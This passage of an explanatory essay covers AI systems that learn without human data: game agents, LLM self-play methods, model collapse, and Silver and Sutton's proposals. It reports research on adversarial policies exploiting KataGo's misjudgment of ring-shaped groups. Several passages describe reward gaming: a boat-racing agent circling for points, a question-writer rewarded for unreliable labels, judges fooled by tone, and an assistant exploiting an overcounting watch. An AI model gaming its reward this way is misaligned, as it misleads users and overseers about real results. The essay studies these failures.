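Here θ is the weights of a game-playing agent, α is the size of the learning step, and η is the weights of a second network, which acts as the learning rule. The second network takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and outputs targets, and the inner loop adjusts the agent to match them. The outer loop then measures how well the adjusted agent plays and changes the rule accordingly. Many agents learned in many games at once, so a rule that helped in only one game would have had little advantage.

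Each agent chose actions and also made predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. In AlphaGo Zero, v has to mean the expected result because the loss compares it with z, but here the rule could give the predictions any meaning that helped the agent learn. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions carried information about upcoming events such as large rewards.

The rule discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed existing rules on those games, including MuZero's. It also outperformed established rules on a set of games that weren't used to discover it, so overfitting alone probably doesn't explain its success. A version developed on 103 environments did even better on unfamiliar tasks.

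This goes further than removing human examples, because a person's choice of what an agent should predict is also human knowledge. People still designed the outer loop, the networks and the games, and the games supplied the rewards. The result supports Sutton's preference for general methods over human design, though it required an enormous amount of simulated play.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman program

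In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned mainly through AlphaZero-style self-play. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it didn't play Go well in general.

The attacker's main strategy is to make a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed loop, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo rates the loop as safe until the attacker is about to capture it, when it is too late to escape.

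People could learn this strategy. In *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023), the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

Self-play can leave such a gap because it tests a player only against opponents with similar habits. If a pattern arises in one self-play game in 10 million, even AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games would contain about three examples. When it arises, both sides misjudge it, so the player in danger often doesn't lose, and the game's result, z, doesn't correct the misjudgment. Random noise in the search makes the program try unusual single moves, but an attack with a ring takes many coordinated moves.

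Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: adding such positions to the training games, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Missing examples therefore can't be the whole explanation.

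A human player who knows that a group is captured when its last adjacent empty point is filled can apply this to a group of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for nearly all the groups that come up in its games but fails for large loops. This resembles the partial rules that LLMs use for addition, though it developed without any human text to imitate. "Superhuman" describes KataGo's results against opponents who play normal Go, and doesn't mean that it understands every position as well as a person does.

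### What games provide

These successes depended on four convenient conditions that are rare in ordinary jobs, such as teaching fractions to a ten-year-old.

A chess program can simulate the result of any move exactly and almost instantly, but no one can calculate how a particular child will interpret an explanation. Learned models can reduce the need for simulation during planning, but MuZero and DreamerV3 still learned their models from vast amounts of easily generated simulated play. If AlphaZero's 44 million training games had been one-hour lessons, one teacher working without a break would have needed about 5,000 years to give them.

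Go and chess also have a clear result that a short program can determine. The teacher can measure the child's score on next week's test, but she wants the child to understand fractions next year and not to hate mathematics. If she maximised the score, she might just drill the child on the test questions. Even in Minecraft, people had to decide which milestones deserved a reward.

Games also allow free resets. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games at no cost beyond electricity, and its search constantly took back moves. The teacher can't return to the moment before a confusing explanation, and one mistake with the magnets at CERN could melt the beam pipe. According to Harris, Silver said in a panel discussion in Heidelberg that RL belongs "in areas where mistakes are small" and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones.

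In a talk the day before, Silver had shown a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. The baby has no exact simulator and nobody keeps score, so learning from experience can't strictly require these conveniences of games. But a baby can easily try again after dropping a toy, and adults keep its mistakes small. A baby also learns from far fewer attempts than any of these programs did, and nobody yet knows how to reproduce that.

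Self-play, finally, provides *an opponent that improves with the learner*. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little, much as an LLM learns nothing from a problem that it fails on all eight attempts. A copy of the program is always about equally strong, so it wins some games and loses others, and the difficulty rises automatically. Negotiators and salespeople have opponents, but those opponents aren't copies of them and don't improve in step with them. The teacher has no opponent, and fractions don't get harder to explain as she improves. A system that learns such work needs another source of problems at the right level. For LLMs, that source has usually been people.

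## Can a language model teach itself with problems it invents?

An LLM has no opponent in algebra or programming, but it can write its own exercises. Learning from them requires a way to determine the right answers to problems nobody has seen before.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model both write and solve programming problems, and used Python, an ordinary programming language, to check the answers. Each problem consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program produces, so that o = p(i). Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item. Given the input [7, 3, 9], it returns 7. Hiding one of the three parts gives three kinds of problem:

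- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Here [7, 1, 8] would also be correct.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on other inputs.

Training repeats the following steps:

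1. The model, acting as proposer, looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program. The software rejects the problem if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky software packages or gives a different output the second time.
3. The same model, acting as solver, tries the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

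The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

| Successes in 8 tries | r | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros exclude problems from which the solver would learn nothing. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems the solver can solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult problems get the most. The estimate of the solver's success rate is also noisy. If the solver succeeds on 2% of attempts, all eight tries will fail 85% of the time, and the proposer will get no reward for a problem that was hard but solvable.

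Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. A coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on the combined average, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs. Models that trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Gains in the combined average increased with model size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

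But Absolute Zero starts from a model already pretrained on a vast amount of human text and code, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The gain depends heavily on the starting model. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, which began with much lower scores, improved by only 3.2 points. People also designed Python, the three kinds of problem and the rewards.

One comparison suggests that self-play mostly made existing knowledge easier to use. The general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 46.8 after Zhao and colleagues trained it with self-play, while the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 46.7. Self-play matched the developers' extra training without anyone supplying problems, but it didn't take the model far beyond what other methods could achieve. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning finds new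 solutions or makes a model more reliable at finding old ones.

Training the proposer to write better problems contributed surprisingly little. When the researchers trained only the solver, the general-purpose model still reached 45.4, so practice at solving problems accounted for 5.6 of the 7 points it had gained. Showing the proposer its earlier problems mattered more. Without them the model scored 43.8, probably because the new problems were less varied.

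### Other sources of answers

Python can check a program but not a history essay, so researchers have since tried several other ways to check answers. The simplest is to have the model check them itself.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with this label, the Challenger's reward is

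1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. Suppose five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15. The label is 12, p is 0.625 and the reward before the penalty is 0.75. If the correct answer was 15, training will make the Solver more likely to repeat its mistake. The reward is highest when only half the answers agree, and a vote that close is a much worse guide to the truth than one where seven out of eight agree. The Challenger therefore has an incentive to find questions with unreliable labels.

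Games avoid this problem because their rules decide who won. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays against itself in three human-written text games: one on a grid, one with betting and one about dividing resources. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *GAMESMITH* that this training carries over to mathematics and general reasoning, but that the supply of games limits it. They had an LLM write 26 more games. Fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see, so the LLM can't corrupt those parts. A second LLM, from a different family, programs each game again from the same description, and the software rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

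GameSmith raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 64.9. Most of the gain came from first training the model to imitate the play and written reasoning of a model eight times its size, which took it to 62.5. Its own self-play then added 2.4 points. Other reasoning data from the larger model would have taken it to 60.8 and SPIRAL's three games to 60.6, so the additional games helped only a little.

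*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles. The Challenger reads a document and takes both a question and its answer from it, and the Reasoner has to answer without seeing the document. The paper gives two reasons why models plateau when they invent everything themselves. Errors in the questions and answers build up, and both roles have the same information, so neither can give the other anything new. A document gives the Challenger information that the Reasoner may not have.

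To check that both roles were improving, the researchers froze one and tested it against later versions of the other. A frozen Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the Challenger improved, and the success rate against a frozen Challenger rose from 55% to 85% as the Reasoner improved. SPICE doesn't need people to write questions, but it still relies on the 20,000 documents that people wrote. If those documents came from a society that believed the Earth was flat, SPICE would teach the model that error.

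*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) moved from questions to tasks that require many actions. One of its test environments, AppWorld, simulates a person's apps. The proposer explores the apps, chooses a task and carries it out, and the software saves the result. For example, the proposer might find a dinner invitation, check the calendar, add the event and reply to the host. The solver starts from the same point with only a description of the task. It succeeds if it makes the same changes to the apps as the proposer did.

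The software also saves intermediate results, so a solver that completes two of three steps gets two thirds of the reward even if it fails the task. With an all-or-nothing reward, a solver that succeeds on 5% of attempts would learn nothing 66% of the time, because it would fail all eight tries.

On AppWorld, an agent with 30 billion weights that trained on tasks invented by a model completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% for one that trained on human-written tasks. The gap is small, given that the human-written data took five months of work to create. The agent also did better on human-written tasks if it practised on its own first. But the model that invents the tasks can set only those it has managed to complete itself, and people still had to build the simulated apps.

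The systems' main results were:

| System | Source of the check | Improvement | Where it levelled off, or what limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 (7 billion weights) | The 3-billion model flattened after about 200 steps on problems like its own; larger ones kept improving |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning (4 billion) | Accuracy peaked in the fourth round of a later 15-round test |
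| SPIRAL | Rules of three games | Gains in mathematics and reasoning | Supply of games |
| GameSmith | Rules of games an LLM wrote | 62.5 to 64.9 from self-play (4 billion) | Benefits grew with the number of game families |
| SPICE | Hidden documents | 35.8 to 44.9 (4 billion) | Still improving after 640 steps; much smaller gains without documents |
| Explorer-Zero | State that the proposer reached | 59.67% of AppWorld tasks, against 51.93% for the next-best self-play method (30 billion) | About 3 points below training on human-written tasks |

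The researchers used different tests, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows.

### AlphaProof and a nearly perfect checker

Lean checks every step of a proof, so a model can't earn a reward with a proof that looks plausible but is wrong. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned from proof attempts that Lean had checked.

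AlphaProof needed problems from people. It began with about 1 million mathematics problems in ordinary language, which a system based on Google's Gemini translated into about 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem is a different theorem, but any proof of it that Lean accepts is still correct and useful practice.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal standard.

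Even a perfect checker can't identify which problems are worth solving. A program could prove 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on forever without making a mistake or learning any useful mathematics. AlphaProof avoided this by using the million human-written problems. Absolute Zero tries to avoid it by rewarding difficulty, but a problem can be difficult and still teach little, such as multiplying two 40-digit numbers by hand.

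### What happens without a check

Models can get worse if developers repeatedly train them on the unchecked output of earlier models. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and rare information tends to disappear first.

Suppose 100 medical reports include one about a rare side effect. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new reports, which replace the originals as training data for the next model. Each new report has a 1% chance of mentioning the side effect, so the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover it. If the side effect survives, it can still vanish in a later round. After enough rounds, it will have vanished in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% every report will mention it. This happens by chance, even if every model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly.

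Keeping the original reports in the training data would prevent the complete loss. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse how much outside data is needed in a simple case. If outside data make up a share αₜ of the mixture in round t, the share of the original error that remains after n rounds is

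(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₙ)

With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half always remains. The outside share can therefore shrink towards zero and still correct the model, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) also finds that reusing a model's output isn't always harmful. In the paper's mathematical game, a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. An opponent can mix the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, into the examples. This does no lasting harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language the generator might face. If the number depends on the language, the opponent can sometimes make an otherwise solvable task impossible.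 Racca and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how severe and how inevitable collapse is in practice.

Unlike the medical example, which has no selection step, Absolute Zero and AlphaProof keep track of which attempts were right, so they don't simply pass on whatever the last model produced.

### Checking can be easier than solving

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only a few seconds to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. This difference is called the *generation–verification gap*. A model can use it to teach itself by making many attempts at a problem, keeping those that pass a check and training on them.

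A model that checks its own answers can stop improving while it still makes mistakes. Suppose 40 of its 100 answers are right, 45 contain errors it can detect and 15 contain errors it can't. It discards the 45 and keeps 55, of which 40, or 73%, are right. If it learns to produce only answers like these, they will all pass its next check, but 27% will still be wrong. Running code in Python or checking proofs in Lean can still catch errors that the model misses, because the results don't depend on the model's judgment.

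Many subjects have no automatic checker like Python or Lean. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On average, the models preferred the right answer only 36% to 54% of the time, whereas guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Explicit marking criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. The judges would presumably do better on ordinary answers, but a model trained on their scores would learn to produce misleading ones, because they are an easy way to earn reward.

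Yu and colleagues also surveyed research on self-play for LLMs and found that most of it concerns subjects where software can check the answer. Zenil and colleagues expect that as proofs, designs and theories become easier to generate, checking them will become the main bottleneck.

### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

Information theory limits what any amount of self-practice can achieve. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the data a model has about it, and Z anything the model produces from those data without further contact with the world. The *data-processing inequality* says that

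I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a new compound is equally likely to be toxic or harmless, and the model has read the result of one test that is right 90% of the time. That result provides about 0.53 bits of information, and certainty would take 1 bit. The model could write a million essays about the compound and train on them all, but it would still have at most 0.53 bits. A second, independent test could tell it more.

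The inequality holds for AlphaZero, even though self-play taught it far more about good play than the rules of Go state. The rules already determine which moves are best, and a computer with unlimited time could work them out by following every possible game to its end. AlphaZero didn't have unlimited time, so its training turned part of what the rules imply into something it could use during a match. This is consistent with the inequality, which doesn't measure how much computation is needed to use information.

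*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure called *epiplexity*, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in data. The paper applies it to patterns made of rows of cells, where a simple rule determines each row from the one before. In classical information theory, none of these patterns contains more information than its rule and first row. But to a limited learner, one rule's pattern contains little randomness or structure, a second looks almost entirely random, and a third contains a good deal of structure to learn. Computation can therefore produce something worth learning even when it adds no information in the classical sense.

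The toxic compound is different from Go because the model's data don't determine the answer. If the answer followed from the rules of chemistry and the compound's structure, enough computation could in principle find it without another test. But computation couldn't reveal whether a particular batch had been contaminated if the data didn't record it.

A system can also be open to outside information about one subject and closed to it about another. Absolute Zero learns something about Python whenever a program gives an output that the model didn't expect, but it can't learn facts that running code doesn't reveal, such as Norway's sales tax rate. R-Zero has no outside source of information during its self-play. It can still improve, because a majority vote makes better use of what the model already knows than a single answer does. Once the model gives the majority answer on its first attempt,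 voting no longer helps.

### When self-play stops teaching

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measured this point in R-Zero. After each round, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then calculated how much harder it was for the small model to predict the next round's text:

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

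If the loss is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. A gain of zero means the new round contains no patterns that the previous one lacked.

The researchers ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. The gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy on separate mathematics problems peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. Simpler warning signs, such as the variety of words in the output, fluctuated without predicting the decline. Five other methods showed the same order of events. The researchers recommend stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. This prevents the decline but doesn't help the model learn more.

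The measure would wrongly count random letters as a large gain because they are very hard to predict. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) therefore uses epiplexity to separate learnable structure from what merely looks random to the model. Problems that are too simple contain little of either, and those that are too hard contain plenty of apparent randomness but little that the model can learn.

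Other experiments also plateaued early. Yu and colleagues trained two mathematics models on labels the models had generated themselves. By the third round, their scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or lowered them. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that another method levelled off after three of six rounds. The researchers had expected a limit because the method amounts to imitation. Rounds can contain very different amounts of training, so three should not be treated as a general limit.

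Training often goes wrong because of the proposer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) finds that the proposer's problems get worse during training if its reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, since a convoluted question full of irrelevant conditions can produce the same success rate as a good one. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that questions can look varied while requiring the same reasoning. For example, a question about trains and one about taps filling a bath may both require only adding two rates. Software that compares wording would count them as different. It may also miss repetition between rounds if it compares questions only within the current batch.

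Larger models seem to keep improving for longer. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which teaches models to use software tools, a model with 3 billion weights was still improving steadily after five rounds, while smaller ones had begun to level off. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-weight model leveled off while larger ones kept improving. The models in all these experiments were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are better evidence about why self-play stalls than about when it would stall in a much larger model.

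*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, discusses a study that traces collapse to bad data entering the training set or rewards losing their connection to reality, and treats it as the normal result of either failure. One remedy is to reintroduce some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) does this by showing R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing some human problems into the Solver's training.

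## What would a general system that learns without human data need?

Language models that invent their own problems still start from human text, and researchers sometimes add more of it when training stalls. Silver and Sutton expect data from an agent's own actions to eventually far exceed human data. They argue that a strong learner soon outgrows any fixed source of training data, while an agent that learns from its own actions gets more advanced experiences as it improves.

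### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's agents would have one continuous stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A language tutor that followed a student for years could assign a month of dull verb drills because they would help her speak better the next year. The agents would also act and observe through much more than text. They could use a computer through its screen, as a person does, monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm.

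The other two features concern reward and planning. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure the results of an action. Human raters usually judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. A grounded reward for a cake recipe could instead come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted. An agent would plan with a learned world model, so before recommending a gym or a health podcast, it could predict how each would affect the user's sleep and heart rate.

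Such a system can still involve people. The person who tastes the cake gives a human judgement, but of the result rather than the proposal. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. Their leading example, AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human proofs.

They are less willing to keep human ways of thinking. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They think moving beyond each framework took experiments and observations. That is a good argument for experiments, but a weaker one against starting from text, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had all studied his work first.

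### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company plans to rely less on human data than his paper proposes. According to Huang and Lin, its "superlearner" would discover all knowledge, from simple movements to scientific breakthroughs, through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. In January 2026, The Decoder quoted the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

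Ineffable has disclosed more about its money and staff than about its method. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply the computing infrastructure. This will include Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Silver told UKTN (2026) that the work needs a sophisticated combination of hardware and software as well as raw computing power, because the system has to generate its experience while it learns.

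In September, six new colleagues received the title of cofounder. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run RL at the company. He was the first author of the *Nature* paper in which a machine discovered its own learning rule.

Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, describes Ineffable Intelligence's plan for agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. She notes that the company was ten months old and had no product. It also does not seem to have published any research results by early October, so the case for its plan still depends on Silver's earlier work with games.

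### A world worth learning in

A learner acquires only skills that are useful in its environment. It wouldn't learn to read a contract by playing chess or Minecraft. A general learner would need a world in which thousands of different skills mattered, and programming one by hand would take an enormous amount of work.

Some developers are trying to generate worlds with neural networks instead. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic scene that an agent can move around in. Transformer reports that agents can stay in such a scene for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk and jump. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says that these generators show "what a viewer would see, not what is". If an agent leaned a ladder against a generated wall, the network might show the ladder staying in place when a real one would slip, and the agent would learn from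 that error.

Oliver Cameron, who heads the startup Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. Transformer adds that an improvement like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take far more data, ideally first-person videos of ordinary tasks. Startups therefore pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. An agent could practise in a world generated from such videos without having to copy anyone, but it would still depend on human data.

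Even a very good simulator might not be enough. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems of the 2010s never made the transition from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that act in the real world to make that transition, but Ineffable has not described such agents so far.

### A reward that works for more than one task

AlphaZero needed only one goal, which was to win. No one can define "be helpful" that briefly, and writing a separate reward for each of a million jobs would make the system depend on human-written tasks again.

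According to Silver and Sutton, the world is full of quantities that could serve as rewards, such as cost, profit, exam results, energy use and "likes". The *reward-is-enough* hypothesis, which they proposed with two colleagues in 2021, holds that maximising even one simple signal could produce broad intelligence if the environment were complex enough. An agent that maximised a café's profit, for example, would have to learn to cook, plan, bargain and understand its customers, though it would also have an incentive to skip food safety checks.

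They therefore sketch a reward that users can steer. A second neural network observes the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and combines measurements into a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the combination might be

reward = steps / 1,000 + hours of sleep − resting heart rate / 10

A day with 10,000 steps, 7 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 60 earns 10 + 7 − 6 = 11. The agent finds it can earn more by nagging the user into walking 25,000 steps, even if he sleeps an hour less, because 25 + 6 − 6 = 25. After he complains that he is exhausted, the reward network learns to ignore steps beyond 10,000, so the second kind of day earns only 10 and the agent goes back to the first.

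The agent learns to increase the reward, and the reward network learns to increase the user's satisfaction. A few complaints from the user could guide months of independent learning. This is a sensible answer to the objection that someone would have to write every reward by hand, but Silver and Sutton only sketch the idea and report no experiment with it.

People already manipulate many of the quantities on their list. Companies distort their reported profits, and schools teach to the exam. Transformer recalls an early OpenAI experiment in which agents steered boats in a racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A user would quickly notice a boat going in circles, but he might not notice that an assistant had learned to choose whichever exercises his watch overcounts.

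### Finding the first success

RL can only reinforce a success that has already happened. If a task takes 12 steps and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of choosing each step correctly, it will complete the task once in 10^12 attempts on average. At 1,000 attempts a second, the first success would take about 32 years on average.

Imitation greatly improves these odds. A learner that had watched an expert and got each step right 80% of the time would finish the 12-step task on about 7% of its attempts (0.8^12). RL would then have plenty of successes to learn from. This is why developers often begin with human examples. Even AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games.

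*ZeroHero* (2026) gives an example of imitation followed by practice. In Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, the agent first imitated an expert that averaged 12 achievements per game. It passed that average after 4 to 6 million steps of its own practice and eventually averaged 14.3. Practice also helped in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but the better of two runs ended at 67.2% success, just below the expert's 70%. Another agent improved from about 50% to 93.3% on household tasks that it had not practised.

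A system without a teacher needs some other way to reach its first success, such as rewards for partial progress. DreamerV3, for example, received rewards for reaching 12 milestones as it learned to get a diamond. If each correct step earned an immediate reward, our beginner would need about 10 attempts per step, or 120 in all, but someone would have to choose the milestones.

Another way is *curiosity*, an extra reward for situations that the agent predicts badly:

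total reward = task reward + β × prediction error

where β sets how much surprise is worth. This encourages an agent to open doors and try tools before anyone pays it to. It can also leave the agent staring at a television that shows static, because nobody can predict static. Researchers can instead reward improvement in the agent's predictions, which static never allows, but improvement is harder to measure. Curiosity also doesn't tell the agent which discoveries matter. A child's environment does some of this work, since adults put interesting objects within reach and keep knives out of it. The "world built to teach" that Huang and Lin describe would presumably do the same.

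### A model to plan with

A good world model lets an agent test actions in simulation, which is safer and uses fewer resources than trying them for real. MuZero and DreamerV3 learned such models for games. According to Transformer, this kind of planning still works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

Errors compound over long plans. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being good enough to build on, and errors are independent, a chain of 100 predictions has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being sound. A plan for a working day could involve tens of thousands of small movements.

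People avoid this by planning in larger units. Someone who wants to catch a train thinks "walk to the station" without planning each leg movement. If an agent's plan had five such units, and each prediction were right 97% of the time, the whole plan would be sound 86% of the time. Silver and Sutton call planning in larger units *temporal abstraction* and count it among the classic RL ideas that the success of LLMs pushed aside. An LLM gets many useful units from human language, which has phrases like "walk to the station", but a system without human data has to discover its own.

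### Enough trials

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If a trial took an hour, as a cooking lesson or a laboratory test might, the same number in sequence would take

4,900,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 560 years

With 1,000 machines working at the same time, it would take 4,900 hours, or about seven months. A rich company could afford that.

Adding machines can shorten the process only so far, because a learner has to see the results of one round before it can do better in the next. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 successive rounds of 4,900 trials, with enough machines to run all the trials in a round at the same time.

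| One trial takes | 4.9 million in sequence | On 1,000 machines | With unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 years | 3.4 days | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 560 years | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 13,400 years | 13 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 month | 408,000 years | 408 years | 83 years |

So learning by trial could be practical for grasping objects but hopeless for medicines whose effects take a month to appear, unless a simulator can replace most of the trials. Silver and Sutton similarly say that the slowness of physical experiments may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

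The 4.9 million figure comes from a single board game. A general learner might need many more trials in total, but it might need far fewer for each new task if it could reuse what it had already learned. Driving gives an idea of how far current systems are from learning new tasks with so few trials. A writer for Transformer got her licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. The AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly she learned, since she had spent years watching the world before she started driving. But a superlearner would have to acquire that background by trial as well.

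### Sutton's big world and the Oak programme

Sutton doubts that any simulator could supply enough useful trials. His former student Khurram Javed explained why in a talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). According to the *big world hypothesis*, in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so even with unlimited data the agent could not store the best action for every situation.

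A courier who can remember only 50 of a city's 5,000 streets, for example, does best by learning the streets in today's district and replacing them when she moves to another, even though the city never changes. Similarly, an agent in a big world has to keep learning even if nothing around it changes. The big world hypothesis explains why a model that has stopped learning would always be missing something. It doesn't show how much that would matter, since a courier with a printed map could do quite well without learning any streets.

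Sutton's objection to synthetic data also rests on this hypothesis. He called synthetic data "a big mistake" on a podcast, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …*. He argued that nobody can generate data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world itself. Somebody also has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that *The Bitter Lesson* warned against.

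Developers still use a great deal of synthetic data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. The Next Web argues that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. That seems right, and Sutton could accept it and keep his main point about people and physical things.

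His objection applies at least as much to Silver's company. If every simulation of the world is microscopic, the one in which a superlearner would learn is too, and someone at Ineffable has to decide what goes into it. Silver could reply that a small world can still teach a general method of learning, which the agent would later use in the real one. Nobody has shown this for a world much richer than a video game. So the two co-authors agree that an agent should learn from experience, but they apparently disagree about where it should get that experience.

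Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features: all parts of the system learn continually, the system learns a separate *step size* for each weight, and it keeps creating new abstractions.

A step size controls how far one mistake moves a weight. In a simple network, the update is

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

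With an error of 2 and an input of 1, a step size of 0.5 moves the weight by 1, while a step size of 0.01 moves it by 0.02. Most LLM training applies one step-size schedule to all the weights, with automatic adjustments. Oak would use each new observation to check whether earlier changes to the weights had helped, and change the step sizes accordingly. Weights that held well-established knowledge could then become hard to change, while others stayed flexible. This would complement continual backpropagation, Sutton's method for keeping a network able to learn.

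The abstractions come from a cycle of five steps. A household robot might go through it like this:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making the feature true.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that opens the door and then stops.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards and what reward it will have collected.
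5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as one step.

The feature "the door is open" can then help build further features, such as "the parcel is inside". This cycle offers an answer to two of the problems above, because subtasks give the robot goals long before anyone rewards it, and options provide the larger units that long plans need.

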